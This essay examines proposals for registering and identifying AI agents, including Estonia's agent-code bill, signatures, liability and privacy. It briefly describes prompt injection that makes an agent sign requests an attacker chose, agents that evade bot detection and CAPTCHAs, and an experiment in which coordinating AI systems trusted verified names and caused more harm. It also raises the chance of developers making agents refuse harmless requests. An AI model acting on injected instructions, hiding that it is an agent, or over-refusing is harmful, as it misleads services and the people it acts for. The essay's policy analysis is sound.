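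Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, thinks some of the press missed the point when they took this to mean legal rights for machines. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) explains that every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but using it requires an identity card or phone and the right PIN. When an accountant files a client's taxes, she logs in under her own code, and the system has a record of what the client has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. When an AI agent does the same job with the client's login, the system records only the client.

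In the design Ilves describes, a person would get a second code for machines, in the same format but starting with a 9. A separate register would link it to the owner. One code could serve any number of agents, since somebody might run dozens of them in a day. The code would therefore show that an AI was acting and for whom, but not which AI. If one of a woman's five agents filed a false tax return, the register would identify her, and she would have to work out which agent had done it. This is probably the closest of the proposals to a number plate, because it leads to the person who keeps the machine.

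Officials narrowed the plan as they drafted it, and in October the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, was proposing to start with individuals and add companies later. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that each person could register one agent. This is either a stricter rule than the one Ilves described or a loose description of one code per person. Authorities would be able to look up the person behind an agent. Vahtras said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own.

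Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. One of its managers, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent does not make it secure, and that the agent would also need something as strong as a citizen's identity card to prove its identity and sign documents. He has a point, since Estonians can safely print their personal codes on invoices only because the code is useless without the card or phone. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery.

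The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. The bill would amend Estonia's Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, the business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

Public services would also need a way to check what an agent with a code is allowed to do. RIA, the state agency in charge of Estonia's information systems, describes in *Reason Reserve / Aruait* a separate project that is working on how an institution can verify an agent's authority and record who was responsible. Parliament has not yet approved the bill, so no agent codes are in use.

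## Whether the number plate is a good model for AI agents

Hadfield and colleagues compare their proposed agent code to a license plate, because it means little until somebody takes it to a registry. The comparison supports marking agents only if the things that make plates work for cars are also true of agents. The argument needs five premises:

1. Each mark belongs to one thing, which is in one place at a time.
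2. Going unmarked is conspicuous, and somebody can stop whoever does it.
3. The issuer knows who has registered.
4. The authorities can reach the person named in the register and make them pay.
5. Anyone can read the mark cheaply.

Cars don't satisfy these conditions perfectly. Some drivers clone plates or leave them off, and Texas drivers could buy tags registered to invented people. Marks for agents could have similar exceptions and still be useful, if the exceptions are about as rare and as easy to catch as they are on the road.

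### One number in two places

If cameras correctly read the same plate in Edinburgh and London an hour apart, two cars must have that number. If an airline in Edinburgh and a hotel in London receive requests with the same agent identifier in the same second, there may be nothing wrong, because the owner may have started two copies of the agent to search faster. Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that anyone who copies an agent's files to a second server also copies its identifier. The identifier alone can't show which copy is allowed to act.

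Agents also start other agents. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The links between IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would lead from a sub-agent back to its owner, and software for running agents can already enforce similar links within one system. In *L3M* (2026), a copy can't have wider permissions than the agent it came from, and retiring an agent also retires the ones it started. But the trail would break wherever an agent started another on a system that kept no record.

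Zhao and Zhao's solution is to let only one copy of an agent act. Before an agent moves to a new server, the software stops the old copy and raises a counter. Any system that checks the counter then rejects work from a copy with the old value. In a supervised test, an agent switched between two AI systems and back five times without failing, and after a planned interruption the software rejected a late reply to the abandoned attempt. But the method depends on other systems checking the counter. If a thief copies an agent along with a working password for a bank account, the bank will accept the thief's copy until somebody cancels the password. Zhao and Zhao say their design does not cover this case.

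An agent can also change its model, the trained system that does its reasoning. Zhao and Zhao define an agent by its identity record, memory and code, so it remains the same agent when its owner switches to another company's model. This definition works well for finding the owner, just as a car keeps its plate after getting a new engine. It works less well for judging whether the agent is safe, because a bank can learn little about the new model from a year of good behaviour under the old one. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) likewise advises against permanently tying an agent's identity to a device, an internet address or one running copy of a model, since any of these may change while the agent continues to operate.

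The simplest way to avoid these problems is to number the owner, as Estonia plans to do. The owner's number stays the same when an agent is copied, creates sub-agents or changes model, because it doesn't refer to a particular agent. The drawback is that a clone can no longer be detected by its appearing in two places too far apart for one vehicle to have made the journey. An owner's number can legitimately appear in a thousand places at once, so a thief's copy would not stand out.

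Spending limits have the same problem. Suppose an agent has permission to spend $100 and passes that permission to 17 copies of itself. Shops that check only the permission could accept a total of $1,700 in orders from the copies. Somebody has to keep a running total, as a bank does for a card.

### What a signature proves

Cryptography prevents the easiest kind of cloning. Whoever copied the number of Lawrence's Golf only had to read it in the street or in an advertisement. Someone who sees signed web requests can't feasibly work out the secret key from them, so they can't sign new requests themselves.

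A valid signature therefore proves that whoever sent the request could use the key. They may have stolen it, borrowed it, or registered it under a false name. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, adds a case in which an attacker can slip instructions into an agent's prompt without taking the key or changing the underlying model. The right agent then signs the request with the right key, but the attacker has chosen what to request.

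The victim of a stolen key could be worse off than Lawrence, who could photograph a sunroof that the other Golf didn't have, because two copies of an agent may have no such difference. Under the plan by Arbel and colleagues, an AI that gives broad permissions to another AI has no legal recourse if the second one misuses them, and the company that owns the key bears the loss. This gives companies a strong reason to guard their keys, but it would be harsh on a small business whose key leaked through a flaw in somebody else's software.

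One large advantage of keys over plates is that owners can cancel keys quickly. When an employee's laptop is stolen, an IT department can cancel that employee's access without affecting anyone else's, whereas Lawrence would have had to give up her registration document for up to six weeks. But cancelling works only once the owner has noticed the theft, and only with services that check for cancelled keys.

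Proof of identity can make things worse if the recipient takes it as proof of good intentions. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes experiments on AI systems that coordinate other agents. When the researchers vouched that the displayed identities were genuine, the final harm rose in every software setup they tested, because the systems gave more weight to a verified name. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 results. The tests used only one model, MiniMax-M3, and others may be less credulous. But a human restaurant owner who sees a tick beside a famous company's name could easily make the same mistake.

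### Refusing agents without a mark

Enforcement should be easier online than on the road. A website can check each request before answering and refuse those without an identifying mark, while a car without plates can keep driving until an officer notices it and has time to stop it.

An unmarked agent may not look like an agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe agents that take over a browser where the user is already logged in. Some can also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots. If such an agent runs on the user's own computer, it connects from the user's usual address with the user's password, so it looks like a returning customer. A car without plates stands out because nearly every other car has them, but an unmarked agent doesn't stand out on a website because human visitors are unmarked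 too.

Puzzles no longer separate people from programs. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that solves every challenge in reCAPTCHA v2, a widely used test, in no more attempts than a person needs. Even before programs could do this, people could hire others to solve the puzzles, for as little as a dollar per thousand by 2010.

Honest agents also have a reason to hide that they are AIs. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. When volunteers noticed, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. The ban was reasonable, since a few hundred such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check articles. But if an agent gets blocked every time it identifies itself, its user will look for one that doesn't identify itself.

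Pattison and colleagues want to change that incentive. Under their proposal, agents would have to identify themselves, while services would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers. New York's motorists got much the same bargain in 1901, when they accepted a mark and towns lost the power to ban them. Large platforms have less reason to accept such a bargain than the motorists did. Amazon already restricts automated access in its terms and has sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that shop on Amazon's site.

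Services could also attract marked agents by serving them better. Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels" with simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that the opportunity might not last, because agents would soon be able to handle the pages built for people, as many now can. A service also can't refuse everything without an ID, since ordinary software has none and may have good reasons to connect.

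### What a missing mark would reveal

Even a service that can recognise agents has to decide what to do about the unmarked ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents send it 1,000,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and that 98% of the harmless requests and 40% of the harmful ones carry a mark.

| Illustrative requests | Harmless | Harmful | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mark | 970,200 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
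| Without a mark | 19,800 | 6,000 | 23% |

An unmarked request is nearly 60 times as likely to be harmful as a marked one, so a missing mark is useful evidence. But more than three-quarters of unmarked requests are harmless. If the service refuses every unmarked request, it blocks 6,000 harmful requests and 19,800 harmless ones, or 3.3 harmless requests for each harmful one. It also lets in the 4,000 harmful requests that have marks.

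Whether that is a good trade depends on what the agents are asking for. A bank would probably accept it for large transfers, where one fraud can cost far more than three delayed payments. A newspaper would probably not accept it for people reading articles. Instead of refusing, many services could, for example, ask for a deposit or have the user confirm by phone.

The result also depends heavily on how many harmless agents carry a mark. If only half of them did, the same 6,000 unmarked harmful requests would be mixed with 495,000 unmarked harmless ones. Only 1.2% of unmarked requests would then be harmful, hardly more than the 1% among all requests, so refusing them would make no sense. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because services have little reason to look for marks until nearly every honest agent has one, and agents have little reason to carry marks until services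 look for them.

Criminals would adapt as well. If the people behind half of the 6,000 unmarked harmful requests responded to a ban by getting a mark, the service would stop only 3,000 harmful requests while still blocking 19,800 harmless ones. The scheme might still achieve something, because an issuer that had checked those people's identities would now have their names.

### Registration bought through somebody else

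A criminal who wants a registration mark can pay a real person to register instead of inventing one. Porcelli gives the example of Idena, a network that checked its members were human by having them all take a test at the same time. Some members then rented their keys to "puppeteers" who controlled the accounts. A registry that inspected passports would be no better at detecting this, since the passport would be genuine and its holder would have agreed to register. After a fraud, the register would identify somebody who had been paid $20 for the use of their name, rather than the criminal.

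Porcelli proposes limiting how many visitors to a website one person can vouch for. A person would use a digital identity wallet, which every EU country must provide, to get a fixed number of anonymous tokens. A website would accept one token per visitor, and the token would show only that some person had vouched for the visit. If each person could appear as only one visitor at a time, an operator who wanted a thousand visitors would have to pay a thousand people. A similar limit would have stopped a thief from registering 1,737 vehicles to one Dutchman. The limit would do much less to stop a fraud that needs only one agent, and because the tokens are anonymous, the website couldn't trace that agent to anybody.

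Making registrants liable for whatever their agents do would raise the price of renting a name. This would seem fairer than in Lawrence's case, because these people chose to lend their identity. But many of them would have no money, so the victim would gain little.

Respectable companies will also stand between the registry and the user. A company that signs its customers' requests with its own key may, like a car rental firm, be the only one that knows which customer was responsible. If it asked customers only for an email address and a prepaid card, a request could be traced only as far as the company.

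### A name that leads to nobody who can pay

Arbel and colleagues note that identified people can still escape liability because they are abroad, dead, hard to find or too poor to be worth suing. This is true of drivers too, but a car has to be on a local road to hit anyone there, and the local police can tow it. An AI agent can defraud people in twenty countries while its owner and the computers it runs on are elsewhere.

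Argentina's plan for companies run by AI shows that making a company liable may not help victims who can't identify it. The government's bill would make such a company pay from its assets for harm its agents cause, and would require the word "Automatizada" in its name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this "a label, not a leash" in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog. They argue that without a register of owners and cryptographic keys, a victim could not find out which company's agents were responsible.

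They are answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. They reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, so it is better for agents to act under registered names with assets that a court can seize. This is partly persuasive, but the assets may be small. The registered companies would generally limit their owners' liability to the money the owners had put in. If a company with $500 causes $50,000 of damage, its victims will be $49,500 short unless a court makes the owners pay because they underfunded it.

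Compulsory insurance dealt with this problem for cars, and it could do the same for agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, suggest insurance or a compensation scheme for victims of fraud by anonymous agents, whose owners may be impractical to trace. A mark might then need to show only that an agent was insured, without identifying anyone. Insurers would at first have little claims history to base prices on, and an agent that can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an hour is harder to insure than a car.

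### Who gets to read the mark

The stranger in Berkeley who remembered part of the Kia's plate had no dealings with the driver and needed no equipment. A bystander can't see the mark on a web request in the same way, because it is visible only to the sender, the recipient and the companies that carry the request. If an agent makes a fake video of a woman and posts it under a stolen account, she can see the video and perhaps the account, but not the request that posted it. Arbel and colleagues give deepfakes as one reason why voluntary registration would fail, since the victim has no choice about whom to deal with.

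Recipients, however, can read marks more easily and accurately than any bystander can read a number plate. Arbel and colleagues estimate that checking a signature against a registry would take between a tenth and a third of a second. The computer can keep a log, so nobody has to remember anything. A small restaurant needn't understand any of this if the company that protects its website checks the signatures.

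But a log is useful only if the service keeps it and the victim can get it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue a signed receipt for each thing an agent does, so that the evidence does not depend on the agent's owner. It concedes that services have no inherent incentive to do this, and none had adopted it. Some services would rather not know whom they are dealing with. A seller of illegal goods is the obvious example, but an ordinary website may also want to avoid the cost of checking and the risk of losing customers.

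### The case against compulsory marks

Because of these gaps, Arbel and colleagues favour compulsory credentials. Agents would have to present them for economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. People acting for themselves would face no new identity checks, and the credentials would not normally reveal an agent's owner to the business.

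That promise about people seems hard to keep. A shop with a legal duty to check agents would first have to identify which customers are agents. Since agents can browse like people, the shop would have to test everyone or risk liability for any agents it missed. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for people who have to prove they aren't AI.

American age checks suggest what that friction could be like. Porcelli reports that in the states that require some websites to verify their visitors' ages, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that do so, and it often asks visitors for a photo of their face and an official ID. Porcelli's anonymous tokens would be much less intrusive. But they require a state-issued wallet, so someone without one, such as a visitor from outside the EU, could be shut out of any site that required the tokens.

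Mukherjee and Chang object that compulsory identification would destroy one of the main benefits of agents, anonymity. An agent could buy a book on an embarrassing illness with a single-use card and send it to a parcel locker, and the shop would learn nothing about the reader. A shop that doesn't know its customer's neighbourhood or race can't use them to set a price. Mukherjee and Chang compare a shop's refusal to serve such agents with the laws that made free Black Americans carry papers. That comparison is strained, since those laws exposed people to jail and enslavement, while a shopper whose agent is refused can usually buy the book in person.

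The privacy argument is stronger, though Mukherjee and Chang accept that anonymity also has drawbacks. Anonymous sales leave customers without the evidence to prove discrimination, and the wealthy are likely to get good agents first. A delivery address or a device's settings could also reveal who the buyer is.

The separate codes that Hadfield and colleagues propose would protect some of this privacy. Where a person could have used a service anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would go further and let the agent show that somebody had authorised it without revealing who. Either way, some organisation may still hold the link between the code and the person, and a hacker or a government could get it from that organisation. Chan and colleagues worry that the mere threat of losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

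China's national system for identifying agents shows how much depends on who holds the records. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which CNNIC, which manages China's internet domain names, issues the identifiers. Knowledge of who is behind an agent is split between two agencies so that neither holds everything. But the design assumes that the state can compel both agencies, so it can make that compulsion somewhat visible but can't protect against it.

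A registrar could also refuse to register someone or cancel their code. A driver who loses a car's registration can still take the bus, but people who rely on an agent for their shopping, banking and tax returns could lose access to much more, especially if services no longer maintained pages that people can use without an agent. Competing registrars would make it harder for any one of them to exclude someone, but some would probably compete by asking fewer questions, and more codes would then be registered under false names.

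### Holding companies liable instead

Governments could avoid much of this by holding an agent's developer, or the company that runs it, liable for the harm it does. California's notices about driverless taxis already go to the company responsible for the software. A large AI company is easy to find, able to pay, and able to correct a fault in every copy of the agent at once, which a user cannot do. A signed request already shows which company's software is acting, so a victim would not need another identifier to know whom to sue.

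The approach fits accidents better than fraud. If a user tells an agent to cheat people, making the developer pay compensates the victims but leaves the user free to try again with another company's agent. A developer that had to pay for every such crime might also make its agent refuse many harmless requests. Some developers also release models that anyone can download, alter and run, and they cannot see or stop what those models do afterwards.

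The law can assign responsibility to whoever made the changes. A reader commenting on Hadfield and colleagues' article at AI Frontiers points out that the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. A company that puts its name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the duties of the original provider. This rule requires no register of agents, but somebody still has to find the company. The rule also doesn't settle who should pay when one agent combines models from several developers and none was obviously at fault.

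Lawmakers could make services liable for the damage agents do on them. A bank that has to refund its customers' losses has a good reason to check agents' marks and limit transfers, and it knows far more about fraud than its customers do. Lawmakers could also make social networks pay for fake accounts. But the safest response for many services would be to block all agents, which is what Pattison and colleagues want to prevent.

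Mukherjee and Chang propose a compromise in which the companies that provide agents keep records of what the agents do and release them only when a judge authorises it. For the restaurant with 20 false bookings, the signature would identify the company, and the company's records would identify the customer. This would need no public registry, and the restaurant would learn nothing about customers who kept their bookings. The scheme would work only for agents that a company runs on its own computers.

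Compulsory marks could then apply to a few dangerous activities. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they would require more of agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or order the synthesis of biological materials. The sellers in these markets are few enough to inspect, and they could require the same identification from every customer, so they wouldn't have to work out which ones were agents. These rules would miss a scammer who runs an agent on his own computer and is paid in cryptocurrency, because he wouldn't need any of these services.
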